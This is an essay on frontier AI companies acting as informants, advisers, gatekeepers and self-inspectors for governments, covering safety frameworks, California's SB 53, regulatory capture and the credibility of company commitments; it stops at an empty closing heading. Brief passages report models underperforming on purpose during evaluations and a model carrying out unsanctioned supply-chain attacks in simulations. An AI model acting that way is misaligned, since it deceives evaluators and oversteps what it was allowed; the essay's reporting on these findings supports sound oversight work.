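# AI companies as trusted intermediaries between governments and powerful AI systems

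## What the intermediary role is

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best-known Western ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, develops the Muse models, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, develops Grok. Microsoft builds its own models and sells the Copilot assistant.

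AI companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI systems. Officials learn from them what a new model can do and ask them which rules would work. Officials also leave much of the decision about who may use a dangerous capability to the companies, and largely accept the companies' inspections of their own work. Nobody formally appointed the companies to this role. They hold it because they have most of what officials would need to do without them.

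### Why governments depend on the companies

The US government understood many earlier technologies well because it helped fund and develop them, but private companies developed frontier AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes critical information about what the models can do as "siloed in private companies". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers know and outsiders usually do not: which data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model scored on the company's internal tests. Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure, but it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data.

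The companies also have the strongest models. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading developers use internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so an official who studies only the public product is studying a weaker system. A university or small agency cannot build its own equivalent, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

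Specialists are scarce in government for a related reason. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited strong technical people, but it pays less than the private sector (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI lists among its leadership former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. These recruits bring knowledge that the state could hardly get elsewhere, but they may also bring friendships and ways of thinking from their old employers.

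Governments depend even more on AI companies for information about models still in development. In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone warned in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that the British government "cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming". Developers had usually disclosed how much computing power they used to train large new models, but OpenAI withheld that figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that companies file reports before training, during training, before release and after it. They argued that early access to the finished model would not replace these reports, because some facts cannot be learned by using a model and others are worth knowing before training ends. Governments have since gained a good deal of early access, but regular reports during training would ask more of companies.

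In a few fields, AI companies depend on the government because it knows more about the risks than they do. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET notes that government evaluators can also use classified data to judge chemical and biological risks.

### Four functions

A company acts as an *informant* when it reports what a model can do. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Policymakers had an urgent interest in that finding, which came from the firms that built the models.

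As an *adviser* on rules, a company tells officials which requirements are workable. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), instructed agencies to design a voluntary testing framework with AI developers. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported on 3 August that the companies were seeing the resulting framework. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the big companies saw the text, but open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, mostly did not. Officials need such advice to avoid writing rules that engineers cannot follow. But the same access can lead to regulatory capture, the shaping of public rules to serve the regulated industry.

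The *gatekeeper* decides who may use a model and for what. Companies do this daily when they vet customers, publish lists of forbidden uses and close the accounts of criminals. Executive Order 14409 extends this role to national security. Under its framework, a developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who receive the most capable models early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A bank or power company on that list can look for security flaws in its software before attackers have the same model, while companies not on the list have to wait for access.

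Finally, a company is the *inspector* of its own work when it tests its models for danger and judges the results itself. The main instrument is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model can meaningfully help a novice to build a biological weapon, for example, then the company will tighten security and restrict how people can use the model. Sixteen developers promised to publish such documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues compared them as they stood around the start of 2026:

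| Company | Dangers the framework covers | What follows at the higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Safeguards and security controls at "High"; a halt to development at "Critical" until specified safeguards are in place |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations under assessment | Stricter deployment or security standards at level 3; levels from 4 upward not yet defined |
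| Google DeepMind | Misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; AI research; models pursuing aims of their own | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | No release at "High"; a stop to development at "Critical" |
| Microsoft | Weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy | Further review and safeguards at "High" or "Critical" |
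| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Extra safeguards in high-risk scenarios, with thresholds set on public benchmark scores |

The documents differ widely in how much they require of the company. Meta's and OpenAI's provide for stopping development, while Microsoft's calls for more review. More important for the intermediary role, in each case the company writes the threshold, runs the test, reads the result and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate that last decision before release. Frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that aviation and nuclear power use.

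ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with car safety, where the US road safety agency crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards. President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the voluntary accord that their leaders signed at the White House in September 2026.

### Relying on someone who knows more

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent, as when a homeowner who cannot climb onto the roof asks a roofer whether it needs replacing. The roofer knows the answer but earns more if it is yes. The problem arises because the homeowner cannot check the answer and the roofer has a conflict of interest, either of which would do little harm alone.

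Both conditions hold for a government and an AI company. Much of the damage a model might do would fall on third parties, so the company does not bear all the harm from the risks it takes. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The company's interests overlap with the government's, since a disaster traced to the company's model would hurt it too, but they overlap least when a test result is ambiguous and a competitor is about to launch.

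Homeowners can protect themselves by getting a second opinion, paying for the survey separately from the repair, or hiring only licensed tradesmen. A government is in a weaker position with an AI company, because it usually did not hire the company and cannot dismiss it. Executive Order 14409 also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them.

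Whether a company can be trusted as an intermediary depends on whether it is competent, whether it has reason to be truthful and restrained, and whether anyone else can check on it.

AI companies' technical lead doesn't guarantee that they can assess their models accurately, so even an honest company can give a government wrong information. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability while being evaluated. Benchmarks can also miss errors. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark results barely changed.

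How truthfully a company reports depends on how much the truth would hurt it. CSET expects companies to resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and to hesitate over reporting harmful incidents because of their reputations. Mulani and Whittlestone saw a subtler danger, that a duty to report could discourage a company from running the tests most likely to turn up bad news, which would let it avoid reporting problems without lying. A company that acts as a gatekeeper or inspects itself similarly needs restraint, because it has to turn away a paying customer or hold back a finished product.

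Of the three answers, the possibility of an outside check matters most because it does not depend on judging a company's motives. It also improves the other two, because a company that expects a second test has more reason to report the first one accurately, and a second team may catch an honest mistake.

### The government's own testers

Two public bodies do most of this checking in the United States and Britain. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The office is now officially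 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI works by voluntary agreement. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 and provide for testing before release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The office is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

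CAISI receives $10 million a year, a fraction of the cost of training one leading model. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the office had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had begun to report informally to the White House. However, NIST, its parent institute, still lists new draft guidance from the office and an item on a Chinese model released in mid-August. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the office more money and support.

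The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's science and technology department. It has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, about eight times CAISI's. It tests leading models before and after release, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that its early access to models has come under threat.

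AISI does publish findings that developers may not welcome. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on.) This is a good outside check on the informant function, but it doesn't help outsiders check the adviser function. They cannot judge whether OpenAI or any other company gave the White House sound advice on the testing framework while the text stays secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not released it in September. Gatekeeping is also hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no public criteria exist for choosing trusted partners,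 and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the models the framework covers and decides which models meet it.

A company may therefore deserve trust in one function but not in another. It might report a dangerous capability accurately and then recommend a rule that burdens its smaller competitors, so its record of accurate reporting would be poor evidence about the quality of its advice.

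### Whose trust

Governments, the public and rival companies want different things from a frontier developer. A government wants early and accurate information, and it can get some of that privately. The public has only what somebody publishes, which is why a coalition from the left and the right called for the release of the testing framework. Rivals worry about their secrets and market share. They need to believe that a competitor will keep its safety promises when they keep theirs, and that what they tell officials will not reach that competitor.

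Steps that build trust between AI companies and the government can make it harder to earn the public's trust. Executive Order 14409 offers developers confidentiality, intellectual property protection and limits on disclosure if they open their models to the government. These terms make it safer for a company to give officials access, but they also leave very little information available to the public.

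## The case for letting developers shape the rules

AI companies and their supporters give five main reasons why developers should help write the rules for their own products. These reasons justify giving developers different amounts of power. A company with a *voice* gives officials evidence and advice, and the officials decide. A company with a *vote* drafts part of a rule or can block it. A company with *final authority* makes a decision that nobody can overrule.

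Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest recent statement of the case in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay shows what a developer argues, but it is no evidence of how Anthropic behaves. Amodei also asks for binding law, so the essay helps show the limits that even a supporter sees in these arguments.

### Knowledge

A good rule targets whatever causes harm, and developers know more about that than regulators do. A regulator who works without them will probably impose useless requirements and miss real dangers, so developers should help write the rules. Amodei supports this with two older ideas. One, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage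 them easily. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) adds that regulations commonly backfire, especially when the technology is changing fast, and should therefore be simple and impose as little burden as possible.

According to Amodei, Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. The company concluded that transparency laws were the right first step. These laws would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to write narrower rules.

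By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence was available, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier models endanger banks and critical infrastructure. He now wants a qualified third party to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He bases this proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Amodei used the knowledge argument to justify postponing detailed law until officials knew more, so the argument weakened as they learned.

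His best evidence that rules written in advance go wrong comes from Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. He gives no data for the figure, but his colleague Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 revision, gives an example. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old version made Anthropic concentrate on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. He worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements to its general security as a result.

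These admissions are a good reason to distrust detailed rules about future models, but they also count against leaving the rules to developers. Anthropic had complete access to its own models and staff, and it still chose some of the wrong requirements. It also struggled to measure the risk of biological misuse, so a government that deferred to it on this question would have had more expert advice but no firm answer. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

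Technical knowledge also cannot settle how much risk the public should accept. The companies' frameworks tend to combine that question with the technical one of how large the risk is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's promise to release a highly capable model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal OpenAI group approves the scenarios behind that judgement. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. Engineers are the right people to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the chance of an attack, but whether the remaining chance is small enough is a political question that the people exposed to the risk have a claim to answer.

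Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised policymakers to use the industry's expertise and to have an independent party verify its safety claims. That gives developers a strong voice, since legislators who refused to hear them would write worse laws.

### Speed

Amodei writes that four years ago AI models could hardly program at all, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. The detailed rules therefore belong in company policies, which a company can revise as soon as it learns something.

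All the large Western developers have signed a version of this reasoning. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), made at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, said that their approaches might change because the science was still evolving, and agreed to explain such changes publicly. The *Commitments* also say that companies should set their danger thresholds with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, which leaves the final decision to the companies. Microsoft similarly says that the qualitative thresholds in its framework offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is immature.

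Company policies change quickly. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and version 3.0 in February 2026, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026.

Legislatures are not always as slow as Congress, however. A California state senator introduced SB 53, a law on frontier AI, on 7 January 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September, though the whole effort took longer because a stricter bill had failed the year before. Legislators can also write laws that allow for later changes. Under SB 53 (2025), a large developer may revise its safety framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), Anthropic itself asked for regulators to have the power to update rules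 as needed. An agency with that power could act in months, and the decision would remain public.

Company policies are easy to revise, which is also their main weakness. A commitment is credible if whoever made it will still have reason to keep it when they would rather not, and a company that can rewrite its promise at any time has not made a credible commitment. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one participant raised this objection to Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development under certain conditions, arguing that if the company could simply change the conditions, it had never committed to pausing. Karnofsky thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change all policies for any reason. That standard is sensible, but someone has to judge which reasons are good, and the company that wants the change is badly placed to do so.

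Amodei thinks that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. He wants governments to pass binding law sooner and does not conclude that companies should fill the gap. Slow government can justify, at most, letting companies draft technical details that a regulator can reject or replace.

### The race to the top

The race to the top is the theory that a careful and commercially successful developer pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Under this theory, the developer first adopts a safeguard and keeps selling its models, which shows that the safeguard is affordable. Rivals then copy it because they do not want to look less safe. Once enough have done so, legislators can require it of everyone. The theory gives a careful company a reason to compete at the frontier, and it gives governments a reason to let such companies go first and to turn their practices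 into law.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had expected its framework to encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, which might then become voluntary standards or inform legislation. Published safety frameworks are the best test of the theory, because they began as company policy and later became part of the law.

### How safety frameworks became law

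METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Karnofsky helped develop it and pitch it to companies before he joined Anthropic. Anthropic published the first framework that September. According to METR's 2024 edition of *Common Elements*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published theirs by the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Seoul promises, which the British and South Korean governments announced, gave the other signatories until the next summit, in France, to publish their own. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

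California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, went further than these documents. It would have required testing and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, which became the report by Bommasani and colleagues. In its comments on the draft report, Anthropic pointed out that many of the recommendations already matched industry practice, including its own. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, then amended SB 53 to follow the final report more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

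In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature credits the major developers with establishing published frameworks as a best practice "already" and "voluntarily", but finds that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, when it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it can face civil penalties.

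SB 53 lets each company set the thresholds and choose the safeguards in its own framework, and so decide how strict it will be. The state then holds the company to that framework. Developers therefore do more than advise on the rules. They help decide the content of their own legal duties, and no official has to approve what they write.

### What the spread of frameworks shows

The norm of publishing safety frameworks clearly spread, and Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit. It published its framework first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before companies made the Seoul promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

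But *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that similar frameworks at rival companies do not prove Anthropic's influence, because shared regulatory pressure could have had the same effect. The timing of the later frameworks fits this explanation. Nine of the twelve frameworks METR lists appeared after governments had obtained the promises at Seoul. Meta published its framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. The LessWrong essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites this delay as a sign of how slow the race is, but February 2025 was also the month of the French summit, which Meta had accepted as its deadline. Even with the deadline, some signatories had not published any framework, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

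Outsiders also did much of the work on California's SB 53. The legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. If a nonprofit conceived the idea, governments set the deadline and advocacy groups brought the bill, a careful developer's example was only one of several causes.

The part of the norm that became law was also the least demanding. Karnofsky writes that requirements to have a framework make up a substantial share of the most promising regulation, but that no legislature has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in development. He explains that in the current political climate, it is generally much easier for regulation to require what developers already do than what none of them does.

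If he is right, companies influence the law by what they decline to do as well as by what they tell officials. A safeguard that no company has adopted looks unproven and expensive, and a legislator who proposes it will hear that it would damage the industry. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, according to Maginative's report on the signing of SB 53. Industry practice can therefore limit how strict the law becomes as well as set its minimum requirements. The California Assembly's analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's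 suspicions.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the law's reach. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic announced a separate framework for complying with it and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In the same announcement, the company praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. In February it revised the voluntary policy, removing language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It made the change openly and explained why, and Williams and Freund note that it kept its existing safeguards.

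That revision tests the race to the top, because rivals can copy weaker commitments as well as stronger ones. Williams and Freund fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They welcome Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. The cost condition limits the promise, because companies most need pressure to adopt the expensive safeguards.

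When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had already conceded that, without such a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. By Anthropic's own account, then, competition can weaken the standards that the race to the top is supposed to raise. A leading developer's practice is still valuable evidence for legislators, because it is hard to argue that a safeguard is impossible when a company uses it every day. That is a reason to study what the most careful company does and to consider requiring more, but not to let the company set the standard.

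### Absence

Officials will consult someone in the industry no matter what any single company does. If careful developers stay out of the discussion, or slow down so much that their models no longer matter, officials will hear mainly from careless ones. Careful developers should therefore stay at the frontier and take part.

Anthropic used this reasoning to defend its 2026 revision. As Williams and Freund summarise it, the company argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. The argument also depends on powerful AI coming soon. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an early statement of Anthropic's strategy, said AI's transformative effects might begin within the coming decade. It also admitted that almost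 everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong.

The claim about who gets heard has some merit. Kwon opposed SB 1047, while Amodei wrote two public letters about it and describes his feelings as mixed. A legislator who heard only Kwon would have known less about which duties a developer could accept.

But the argument works only if somebody can identify the careful developers, and any company can describe itself as one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI could each say that its absence would leave the field to somebody worse, and a government could not tell which of them was right by comparing their statements. The argument would also justify going ahead with almost anything, because there is nearly always a less careful rival that would otherwise lead.

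Officials can also get advice from people outside the AI companies. California got its main technical advice from a group led by scholars at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, and Britain has government scientists who test the models themselves. Officials would be worse off without a careful company's advice, but they would not have to rely only on less careful companies.

If competition keeps any one company from being careful alone, the remedy is a rule that binds them all. Williams and Freund used this argument to criticize Anthropic in early 2026, saying that it advocated less for stronger regulation than its own reasoning required. Karnofsky accepts the premise, saying "We can't leave this up to the companies". Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing partly answers the criticism. The lack of a binding rule is thus a good reason for a careful company to take part in hearings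 on one, and its competitors and critics should take part too.

### Balance

The last argument is that companies should keep some power as a check on the state. Capable AI could let a government watch its whole population or command an army of drones that never refuses an order. Existing constitutional protections may not prevent this, because the people who wrote them assumed that such work would need the cooperation of many people. A company that controls a leading model can decline to supply it for these purposes.

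Amodei shares the fear. He writes that a fully automated drone force might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to, and that AI could infer the intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available data. But he also distrusts companies. He worries that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". His historical examples are the East India Company and the American corporations of the Gilded Age, which grew powerful enough to capture the state or to act like one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his January essay called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments.

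His remedies for the abuse of AI by the state mostly rely on public institutions. He suggests that courts or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to analyse for surveillance. People facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. For companies, he recommends regulation and more separation of powers than private firms usually have.

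A company's refusal can still matter while such laws are missing. Anthropic declined to relax its restrictions on military use, which led to a contract dispute with the government and a court fight. But a refusal stops a practice only as long as no rival will sell a substitute. It also lacks the safeguards that make a court's veto tolerable, such as the judge's duty to give reasons and the losing side's right to appeal. A chief executive can reject an elected government's request without either safeguard, even when the request is legitimate.

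Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to justifying a veto for developers, but only over their own participation. A developer may refuse to help with mass surveillance, as a printer may refuse a job. That right does not entitle it to decide what the state may do with another supplier's model, or exempt its own model from safety rules. A statute would better protect citizens who fear what a future government might do with AI, because it would bind the government whichever company it bought from.

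## The conflict-of-interest objection

When a frontier AI company advises a government on AI rules, it supplies the evidence, proposes the rule and profits from the result. Critics conclude that its advice is suspect even when its staff are sincere. The staff decide which dangers to study, which tests to run and which safeguards count as practical, and each time a reasonable person who believes in the company can pick the option that also helps it. An official who found the staff honest would still not know how much their choices had biased the advice.

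"Suspect" here means that officials should give the advice less weight until someone with a different stake has checked it, though the advice may still be right.

### Capture theory

Economists first studied this problem in older industries. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. He was disputing the common view that regulation exists to protect the public.

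The state can compel people to do things, which no company can. Stigler listed four benefits an industry can get from this power: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected industries to prefer barriers to subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. The board that regulated American airlines had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

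Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that every American state had in the early 1930s. The railways wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. He found stricter limits in states where rail journeys were short, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so private interests and concern about highway damage each explained part of the pattern.

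In Stigler's account, industries tend to win because their opponents have little reason to organise. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, but each consumer lost too little to study the issue, while every refiner had a strong reason to. He therefore thought it was pointless to preach to regulators about their duty. He thought reformers had to change who supported regulators politically and what regulators gained from serving the industry.

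He probably claimed too much. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later listed overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses, and some of his evidence was weak. When he studied why some states licensed eleven occupations earlier than others, only nine of his 22 estimated effects were statistically significant.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, adapted the theory to AI. They call a policy captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. By this definition, good advice that profits a company is not capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators wrote without the industry's help. The definition also covers rules that are too weak, whereas people debating AI usually use "capture" to mean only rules so strict that they keep newcomers out.

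The study consisted of 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and none of them then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. They named these channels most often:

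| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems, measurements and remedies and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, meet officials privately, speak at hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers who then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively |
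| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill and prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists and their coverage |

A company that officials already consult can easily set the agenda. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a case of a company offering a default approach before officials had chosen one, though they add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A former congressional staffer told them that companies like to fight over technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more of.

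Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority feared capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using rules against competitors. One of the three said developers were not yet trying to shut out rivals because they had not managed to commercialise their products, a reason that no longer holds. These counts reflect what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, not how often each channel changed a law.

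### When a promise is credible

Stigler's advice to look at rewards instead of preaching suggests a test for a company's promises. If a company cares only about money, it will keep a promise when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if detected:

*gain* < *chance of detection* × *loss*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has promised to hold back any model that fails a safety test. A model fails, and delaying its release would cost the company $2 billion. If the company released the model anyway and outsiders found out, it would lose $5 billion in customers, contracts and lawsuits. The company therefore has a financial reason to keep its promise only if the chance of detection is above 40% (2/5).

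Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The table applies each maximum to the invented example, assuming the model cost $1 billion to train.

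| Fine added to the $5 billion loss | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| $1 million (SB 53) | 39.99% |
| $10 million (SB 53 before the reduction) | 39.92% |
| $100 million (SB 1047, first violation) | 39.2% |
| $300 million (SB 1047, later violations) | 37.7% |

The SB 53 fine makes almost no difference. It would equal one two-thousandth of what the company gained, so without the commercial losses, even certain detection would not deter a single violation. The larger fines in SB 1047 would not have changed the result much either. If outsiders had only a one-in-five chance of discovering the release, the fine would have to be $5 billion to deter it.

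SB 53 probably does more by raising the chance of detection. It protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A violation that is discovered can lead to the much larger commercial losses. But the law exempts statements about risk that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a company that misread an ambiguous test may not have broken the law.

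The condition does not account for conscience. Many people at these companies would refuse to release a dangerous model however profitable it was, and a government may be right to expect that of them, but it cannot measure their conscience in advance.

Advice is harder to police than a promise. A company that recommends a rule that suits its own interests has broken no commitment, and if the rule fails years later, the company can say that it looked sensible at the time. The chance of detecting self-serving advice is therefore close to zero, so even a very large penalty would do little to deter it.

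### The money at stake in late 2026

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81 billion, the most in Wall Street's history, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion.

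Ortutay also reports that Anthropic was unprofitable under standard accounting rules and had $6.2 billion of debt. It had committed, through leases and other deals, to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion was due within 12 months, or about $190 million a day, whether or not the next model was on sale. Before the listing, investors worried about a possible regulatory crackdown by Congress, so the rules on which Anthropic advises officials can now affect its share price.

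OpenAI is still private and under more pressure. In August, its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner. By then, Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue and OpenAI's losses were widening (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less interested than it had hoped, and by 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised about $75 billion when it listed in June. Google, Microsoft and Meta have large businesses besides AI models, so a late model threatens them less, although AI rules can also affect the products that use their models.

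Sums this large could make promises more or less credible. One percent of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading is $17.5 billion. If news of a broken promise cost shareholders that much, about a 12% chance of detection would be enough to deter breaking the $2 billion promise in the example. But shareholders may not care about the promise, and some might welcome the earlier launch. The gain from launching first has also grown with the companies.

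### Four different criticisms

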